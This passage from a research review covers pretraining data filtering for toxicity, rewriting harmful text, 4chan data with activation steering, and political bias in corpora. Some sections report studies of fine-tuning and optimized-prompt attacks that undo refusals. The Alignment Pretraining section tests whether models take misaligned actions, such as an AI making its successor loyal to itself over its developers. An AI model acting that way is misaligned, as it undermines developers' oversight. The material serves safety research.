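| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT (trained on banned subreddits) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

These percentages come from 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The 76.8 percent is therefore the share of flagged sentences mentioning transgender people that C4's list caught, not the share it would remove of all sentences mentioning them. Finding out whether filters remove more text about transgender people overall would require flag rates for all sentences that mention each group. The comparison does suggest that differences between groups come mainly from the word list, because Dolma's classifier treated the groups much more alike.

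The researchers also had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. The students' most common reasons for defending a sentence were that it contained practical information or a political opinion. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters are probably right more often in an ordinary corpus. Even so, the students' judgments show that a person would quickly recognize many of the filters' errors.

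### The case for filtering, and proposed repairs

These errors have led researchers to opposite conclusions. As Longpre and colleagues recount, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* recommended against filtering because so little text from minority communities remained in C4. Alexandra Luccioni and Joseph Viviano found that C4 still contained a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text, and called for stronger filters. Both criticisms can be correct, since the same filter can miss hateful pages and remove harmless ones.

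One defense of filtering is that much of the removed text has little value. Sexual content made up more than half of the toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Another defense is that later corrections may not last. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Pretraining* with a model trained on ordinary web text. After post-training with safety examples, the model refused nearly all harmful requests, but after a little further training on grade-school math problems, it complied with 38.8 percent of them. Kini and colleagues also found, using reasoning examples, that harmless further training can bring unwanted behavior back. The risk of such reversals is a good reason to act during pretraining, but not necessarily to delete text.

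Most proposed fixes concern the labels and the people who choose them. Xu and colleagues suggest better instructions for annotators, which would make labeling more expensive, and training methods that work despite biased labels, which they considered far from perfect. Stranisci and colleagues want developers to publish how often a word list flags text about different groups, consult members of those groups, and test filters on text those members provide. The developers of Dolma checked their toxicity classifier on several English dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable exception.

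Developers can also filter individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Token filtering had a better trade-off than document filtering between removing unwanted abilities and preserving the rest, and its advantage grew with model size. In principle, a token filter could remove "you idiot" from a comment and keep the advice. But the experiments concerned dangerous capabilities, not toxic language. An insult may also be harder to isolate than a technical term, because the hostility often depends on the whole sentence.

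### Hateful text and text about hate

Most filters have only two categories, so they may treat a history of lynching and a page that celebrates it alike, since both can contain the same words. Mendu and colleagues instead used three labels for each of five kinds of harm, including self-harm, sexual content, and hate and violence. "Safe" text does not involve a harmful subject, "topical" text discusses one without promoting it, and "toxic" text promotes or encourages harm.

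The distinction affects a large amount of text. The table shows the share of pages in three web collections that were classified as hate and violence.

| Collection | Topical | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| C4 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| FineWeb | 3.5% | 0.3% |

Pages about hate and violence ("topical" pages) were 6 to 12 times as common as pages that promoted them ("toxic" pages). A set of 100,000 FineWeb pages would contain about 3,500 topical pages and 300 toxic ones. A filter that mistook a tenth of the topical pages for toxic ones would delete about 350 of them, more than the total number of toxic pages.

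The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI model, to assign the labels. They then compared its labels with those of two experts on 491 web pages. Precision is the share of flagged pages that were toxic, and recall is the share of toxic pages the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 Omni with the instructions | 0.87 | 0.79 |
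| Gemini 2 Flash with the same instructions | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The instructions helped GPT-4 Omni find many more toxic pages than Perspective without flagging more harmless ones. They worked much worse with other models, because the researchers had refined them for GPT-4 Omni. Precision would also be lower in a real corpus, where toxic pages are far rarer than in this test.

To sort pages more cheaply, the researchers used GPT-4 Omni's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. Measured against the larger model's labels, HarmFormer had an overall precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81. It did worst on hate and violence, the category that matters most for hostile forum text, with a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.44. Many errors involved news reports that repeated someone's hateful statement.

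Mendu and colleagues showed that a language model judge can sort pages more accurately than Perspective. They did not train a model on the filtered text, so they did not test whether filtering this way produces a less hostile or better informed model.

### Rewriting instead of deleting

Maini and colleagues trained models on data in which they had rewritten much of the harmful text instead of discarding it. To find that text, they had GPT-4o mini rate a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Two cheaper classifiers then rated the rest, and the researchers used the higher rating for each page to miss as little harmful text as possible.

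Llama 3.1 8B rewrote moderately harmful pages, rated 1 to 3, to include an explanation of why the subject is sensitive. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching and racism to a child. Pages rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. The researchers also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. In total, they generated about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text.

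They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the corpus. Each model received the same kind of post-training with safety examples, followed by the math problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
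| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags also added | About 8% |

The researchers inserted the warning tags, which are special tokens, at random places in harmful passages. When the finished model writes, its software estimates how likely a tag is to come next and drops the continuations most likely to be followed by one. Adding the tags only in post-training was much less effective, and about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded.

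The increase from 38.8 to 43.8 percent is the most surprising result because it suggests that removing all harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think the model had too little exposure to harmful text to respond to it properly. This would fit Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models are worse at recognizing toxicity. The increase does not contradict their finding that filtering reduces toxic output, because a model can write fewer insults and still comply with more harmful requests.

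The improvements are harder to attribute to any one cause. Rewriting added new text by another language model, much of it careful in tone, and the refusals showed the model exactly the behavior that earns a good score on the test. The researchers could have separated these effects by adding an equal amount of rewritten text on harmless subjects. The measured side effects were small. The models did about as well as the ordinary model on standard tests and refused no more of 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, although the paper's introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness.

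Rewriting can also lose information. The printed part of the conversation about the postcard leaves out Duluth, the date and the number of victims. The loss would be greater for forum text, because an angry thread rewritten as a lesson no longer shows how people argue. A model trained on it might learn why an insult is harmful but see few examples of the slang and coded language people use in insults.

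## Keeping hostile text and correcting the model afterwards

Most people only use a model after post-training, so a developer could leave hostile text in the corpus and correct the model's behavior later. What the model learned first would hardly matter if the correction worked completely, but filtering would be safer if the correction only suppressed that learning. A model trained on more hostile text may also be easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with text from 4chan in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

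### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

The researchers trained several versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch. Every version received the same amount of clean web text from C4, so none could do worse simply from having less of it. The researchers added posts from 4chan's politics board in steps of 5 percent, from none to 25 percent, which increased the corpus from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice, with different random starting points.

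The 4chan text barely affected general ability. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, scores on the MMLU exam questions rose from 31.2 percent without 4chan to 32.8 percent with 20 percent 4chan, where guessing would give 25 percent. The models also got better at recognizing toxic statements, as Longpre and colleagues had found. But their own language became more toxic as the share of 4chan rose to 20 percent.

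Li and colleagues then tried to correct the models, mainly with activation steering. As a model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that separates toxic from harmless text. While the model writes, the software moves the activations away from the toxic end:

new activations = h − αv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the toxic direction (with length 1) and α for the strength of the correction. The researchers applied this to 30 of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens.

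With steering, the trend reversed, and output became less toxic as the share of 4chan text in the training data rose to 10 percent. Above 10 percent, toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

The table compares the clean model with the 10 percent model. Perspective scores toxicity from 0 to 100. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a higher loss suggests the correction has damaged the model.

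| Correction | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences (DPO) | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
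| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

In every row except the first, the model trained partly on 4chan was less toxic than the clean one. However, the same steering strength damaged the 4chan model more, so comparing corrections with a similar loss is fairer. Medium steering gave the 4chan model a loss of 2.85, and strong steering gave the clean model a loss of 2.88. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage was clearer at weaker settings. The steering that produced its lowest toxicity scores also damaged it heavily, giving a loss of 3.23, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 25, compared with 13.5 for the uncorrected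 clean model.

The result for direct preference optimization (DPO) may matter more to developers than the steering result, since DPO is a common part of post-training. DPO trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, without a separate reward model. It barely changed the clean model's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts but reduced the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 13.0, with almost no difference in loss between the two corrected models. Training on example answers gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage, about 2 points on each test.

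The researchers also tried to get harmful answers from the models using 200 prompts, each with an automatically optimized string of text attached. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46 percent of prompts for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model, a difference of 15 prompts that could easily be due to chance.

### Why a familiar concept may be easier to suppress

Li and colleagues propose that a concept has a more separate internal direction in a model if it appears often in training. A model has to represent far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, its direction may lie close to that of an unrelated concept, in which case steering the model away from toxicity also disturbs the unrelated concept.

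They measure this overlap with a quantity called entanglement. If vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is

Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

The product vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. The measure ignores the sign, because moving toward one concept while moving away from another is also interference.

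Suppose the direction for toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with the direction for informal language. Shifting the activations by 10 units to reduce toxicity then also changes informality by 8 units, and the model may start to sound stiff. With an entanglement of 0.2, informality would change by 2 units.

Some entanglement is unavoidable. Three directions in a flat plane can at best lie along lines 60 degrees apart, which gives each an entanglement of 0.5. In general, for N concepts in M dimensions, with N larger than M, the most entangled concept has an entanglement of at least

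√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

The researchers built a tiny model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which the bound is

√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) = √(8/44) ≈ 0.43

The 12 "concepts" were short repeating sequences of symbols, four from each of three generators. The researchers varied how much data one generator contributed and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Sequences with plenty of data had an average entanglement of about 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum. Rare sequences were more entangled, but their entanglement fell toward that of the others as they became more common.

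The tiny model supports the first half of the explanation, that rare concepts overlap more with others. The evidence from the language models is less direct, because nobody can count all the concepts in a real model. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each attention head's activations to distinguish toxic from harmless ToxiGen texts. On average, the probes were about 1 percentage point more accurate for the model with 25 percent 4chan data than for the clean one. The 4chan model also had more heads whose probes were highly accurate, which matters more for steering because steering uses only the best heads.

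The researchers also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxic direction in each model, and counted about 6 toxic words in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model. Both findings suggest that the 4chan model represents toxicity more clearly. But a probe can become more accurate without the direction becoming less entangled, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

The experiment also lacks a comparison model trained with the same amount of polite forum text. 4chan posts are hostile, but they are also informal and conversational, and C4 contains less informal, conversational text. The comparison could have tested whether hostility itself made the correction easier. The experiment also used Perspective to score the output, with the weaknesses described earlier. The probes were trained on ToxiGen, which may partly explain why steering worked better on that test.

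The best share, 10 percent, is specific to this small model and corpus, and the researchers advise developers to find their own by experiment. It is also well above the share of toxic pages that Mendu and colleagues found in ordinary web collections. The result is therefore a reason to test a lighter filter, but not to add 4chan to a general corpus.

### Removing medicine and removing insults

A 2026 experiment seems to contradict Li and colleagues. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford removed medical text from pretraining as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that removing it token by token made the model easier to control on medical questions.

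Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the researchers replaced each medical token with a placeholder. In another, they left the medical tokens visible as context but did not train the model to predict them. In a third, they removed whole documents that a classifier had labeled medical. They then trained each model to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones, and tested it on new questions of both kinds.

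The model trained with placeholders refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model that kept medical tokens as context refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered model. Removing whole documents worked badly, because the resulting model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford argue that the contradiction is only apparent. After token filtering, a medical question contains words the model has hardly been trained on, so the model only has to learn to refuse when the words are unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxic language, because most of its words also occur in harmless text. "People from that country" might begin a compliment, a census report or a claim that they are all thieves. To recognize toxic language, a model has to learn what the words mean in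 combination, and it may need toxic examples to do so.

They tested the explanation by using probes to distinguish two medical subjects, neurology and infectious disease. Filtered models did this poorly, although they could separate medical from other text about as well as the unfiltered model. The filtered models had apparently learned to recognize unfamiliar text without learning much about its content. That is enough for refusing all medical questions, but it would be less useful for a model that must answer a question about a slur's history but refuse to use the slur against someone.

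Removing a whole subject can also make a model less useful if the subject has harmless uses. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared a filter that removed only explicitly unsafe text with one that removed everything related to it. With the narrower filter, attackers who trained the model further could still bring back unsafe behavior in 43 percent of cases. The broader filter reduced this to almost zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73 to 54 percent.

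### Evidence for acting during pretraining

Other experiments support removing or suppressing hostile text early. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) used very small models and a corpus in which 3.4 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced measured bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by a similar amount but did not reduce bias as much. This comparison, which Longpre and colleagues did not make, shows that the content of the removed text mattered, as well as the amount.

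*IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimated which training tokens contributed most to toxic output, then changed the training objective to suppress their effect. In the best cases, this reduced toxicity tenfold compared with an uncorrected model and threefold compared with DPO and another standard method. These results show that developers can make a model less toxic without deleting whole documents or waiting until post-training.

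Rewriting toxic posts is a compromise between keeping them and removing them. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100,000 pairs of 4chan posts, removing the toxicity and keeping any useful facts. Perspective rated the rewritten posts as less toxic than ordinary conversations generated by Gemini Pro 1.5. A model trained on them could learn what the posters were discussing, but it would have few of the toxic examples that Li and colleagues consider useful.

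The timing of such measures also matters. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags that Maini and colleagues developed. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced this material at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent or not at all. Before they added it, each model received only safe text.

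With ordinary text generation, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and the models that received the new material after 20 or 60 percent of training were the safest. Probes separated safe from harmful text best when the material came at the start, especially with warning tags. Li and colleagues had similar probe results, but here the model with the clearest separation did not produce the safest ordinary output. Clear separation helped most when the software used the tags to reject risky continuations. Sam and colleagues did not add raw hostile posts, so their results support explaining or labeling harmful text more than leaving it as it is.

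### What survives post-training

There is good evidence that post-training often doesn't erase earlier learning, so these choices can still matter for a finished assistant. Xing and colleagues, for instance, could only partly repair a model trained on short popular tweets. Maini and colleagues' model, trained on ordinary web text, completed 44 percent of harmful prompts before post-training. Training it on math problems after post-training brought much of this behavior back, although the two tests used different kinds of prompts.

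*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's behavior depends on the text about AI in its training data. This text includes novels about murderous computers, news about chatbots and technical papers on how AI might deceive people. A model asked to act as an AI assistant could draw on all of it to predict what such an assistant would do.

The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed other intelligent machines negatively, about 9 percent of the corpus. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1 percent of training. The third model's synthetic documents described AI systems that behaved badly, and the fourth's described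 AI systems that considered behaving badly but chose not to.

They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action is the one that serves the AI against its developers' wishes. The table shows how often each model chose that action in the 2,671 scenarios for which the researchers had generated synthetic documents. The ranges cover results under four different instructions given to the finished assistant, such as to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

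| Pretraining text | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34–41% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 28–33% |
| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 21–27% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 9–14% |

Adding text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. It lowered the base model's rate by 36 points, and after identical post-training the model's rate was still 22 to 29 points below that of the model trained on ordinary text. The synthetic documents described situations very similar to the test, which could have inflated the effect. But the base model's rate also fell from 40 to 6 percent on 1,503 other scenarios that had no matching documents.

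Filtering had a smaller effect, and less of it remained after post-training, when the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models shrank from 14 points to between 4 and 10. When the researchers added text about well-behaved AI to both models' training data, the gap largely disappeared after post-training. A developer who adds such text may therefore gain little from also filtering, at least on this test.

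In the third row, text about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training this model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Like Li and colleagues, Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training corrects a behavior more easily if the model has learned it well. However, when they added such text only near the end of pretraining, the finished assistants chose the misaligned action 42 to 48 percent of the time, more often than the model trained on ordinary text. Familiarity with the behavior therefore can't explain both results on its own. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the difference may also be due to chance.

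Another weakness of the test is that choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Two ordinary open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, chose the misaligned action in only 8 to 17 percent of the same scenarios after their own, more extensive training. Good results are therefore possible without the special documents, although the documents might improve those models too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* points out that the study did not cover the largest models, the training that teaches models to reason, or realistic tasks in which a model acts on its own.

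The kind of later training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) examined a model that had learned compassion toward animals in midtraining and scored 60.2 percent on a 30-question test of compassion. Further training on general examples of helpful answers lowered the score to 35.7 percent. After training on programming, the score was 65.2 percent, which was not significantly different from the original. The general examples taught the model a new way of answering all kinds of questions, while the programming examples had little bearing on how it answered questions about animals.

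The text a model sees just before post-training can also affect how well it keeps the habits it learns in post-training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained one copy of a model on a final 500 million tokens of web text and another on the same amount of safety-related text, then gave both the same post-training. The copy trained on safety-related text lost less of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. On one of three tests, its measured loss was 35.7, compared with 51.2 for the other copy.

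### Political opinions in the training data

The Tice and animal compassion studies concern values that researchers deliberately added. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for values already present in ordinary training data. They sampled documents used to train three open models and had two language models classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

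| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
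| Preference data (Olmo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, and the imbalance was greatest in the post-training data, which contained less political text overall and especially little right-leaning text. The true imbalance may be larger, because on a test set of news articles the classifier identified only 59 percent of left-leaning articles, compared with 75 percent of right-leaning ones.

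The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight broad issues, such as migration, welfare and environmental protection. For each issue, they calculated the stance of a corpus as

(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 75 documents support a larger welfare state and 25 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The researchers measured a model's stance by asking it to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting guides. To reduce the influence of a model's tendency to say yes, they used several wordings of each statement, including negated ones, and collected 2,160 answers per statement.

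Across the eight issues, the correlation between models' stances and those in their training data averaged 0.88. This average covers seven model-dataset pairs, five of which involve Olmo 3. For Pythia and the Pile, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers. For Olmo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 in the base model and rose to 0.96 after training on example answers. Most of the agreement thus existed before post-training, although base models answered less consistently.

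A high correlation across eight issues can't establish that the training data caused the model's opinions. With so few points, even the size of the correlation is uncertain. Falcon's was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the opinions are. If a model leaned three times as far left as its corpus on every issue, the correlation would still be perfect.

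A more serious problem is that the pretraining corpora resemble each other. Their stances had an average correlation of 0.96, so a model's opinions would also match a corpus it had never been trained on. Suppose the stances of Dolma 3 and RefinedWeb correlate at 0.96. Since the Olmo 3 base model correlates with Dolma 3 at 0.92, its correlation with RefinedWeb must be at least

0.92 × 0.96 − √(1 − 0.92²) × √(1 − 0.96²) ≈ 0.77

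We can't tell from the correlation which documents affected the models' answers, or whether the corpora and the answers share some other cause. For example, certain positions may be both popular among people who write online and easy to defend in a short answer. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as an association.

To show causation, researchers have to change the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for post-training in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They selected survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then trained base models on eleven mixtures of these answers, raising one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 percentage points.

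When more than half of the training answers came from one group, the models sided with that group by an even larger margin than in the training data on reworded versions of the same questions. They also moved toward the majority on new questions, but less strongly. This is some reason to take the lopsided post-training data seriously, even though political documents make up only a small part of it.

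Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the preferences they had created. Training the model again on example answers, drawn about equally from both groups, brought it close to neutral. DPO on the same balanced mixture left most of the original preference in place, and canceling a strong preference required a clear majority of answers from the opposing group. For some models, methods that reward or penalize the model's own answers could not restore the balance with any mixture. However, these preferences came from earlier post-training, and preferences learned over trillions of tokens of pretraining might be easier or harder to remove.

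None of these results can be attributed to forums specifically. Tice and colleagues removed documents about AI by topic, whether they came from a novel, a news site or a discussion thread. Their web text came from DCLM, whose quality classifier was trained partly on Reddit answers, so every version of their model shared that influence. Ceron and colleagues classified documents by political leaning rather than by source. The Pile includes Hacker News and pages linked from Reddit, but their analysis does not separate these from the dataset's books and other web pages. Reddit's users are more likely to be Democrats than Republicans, so it is reasonable to suspect that forum text contributes to the political imbalance, but its share of the effect is unknown.
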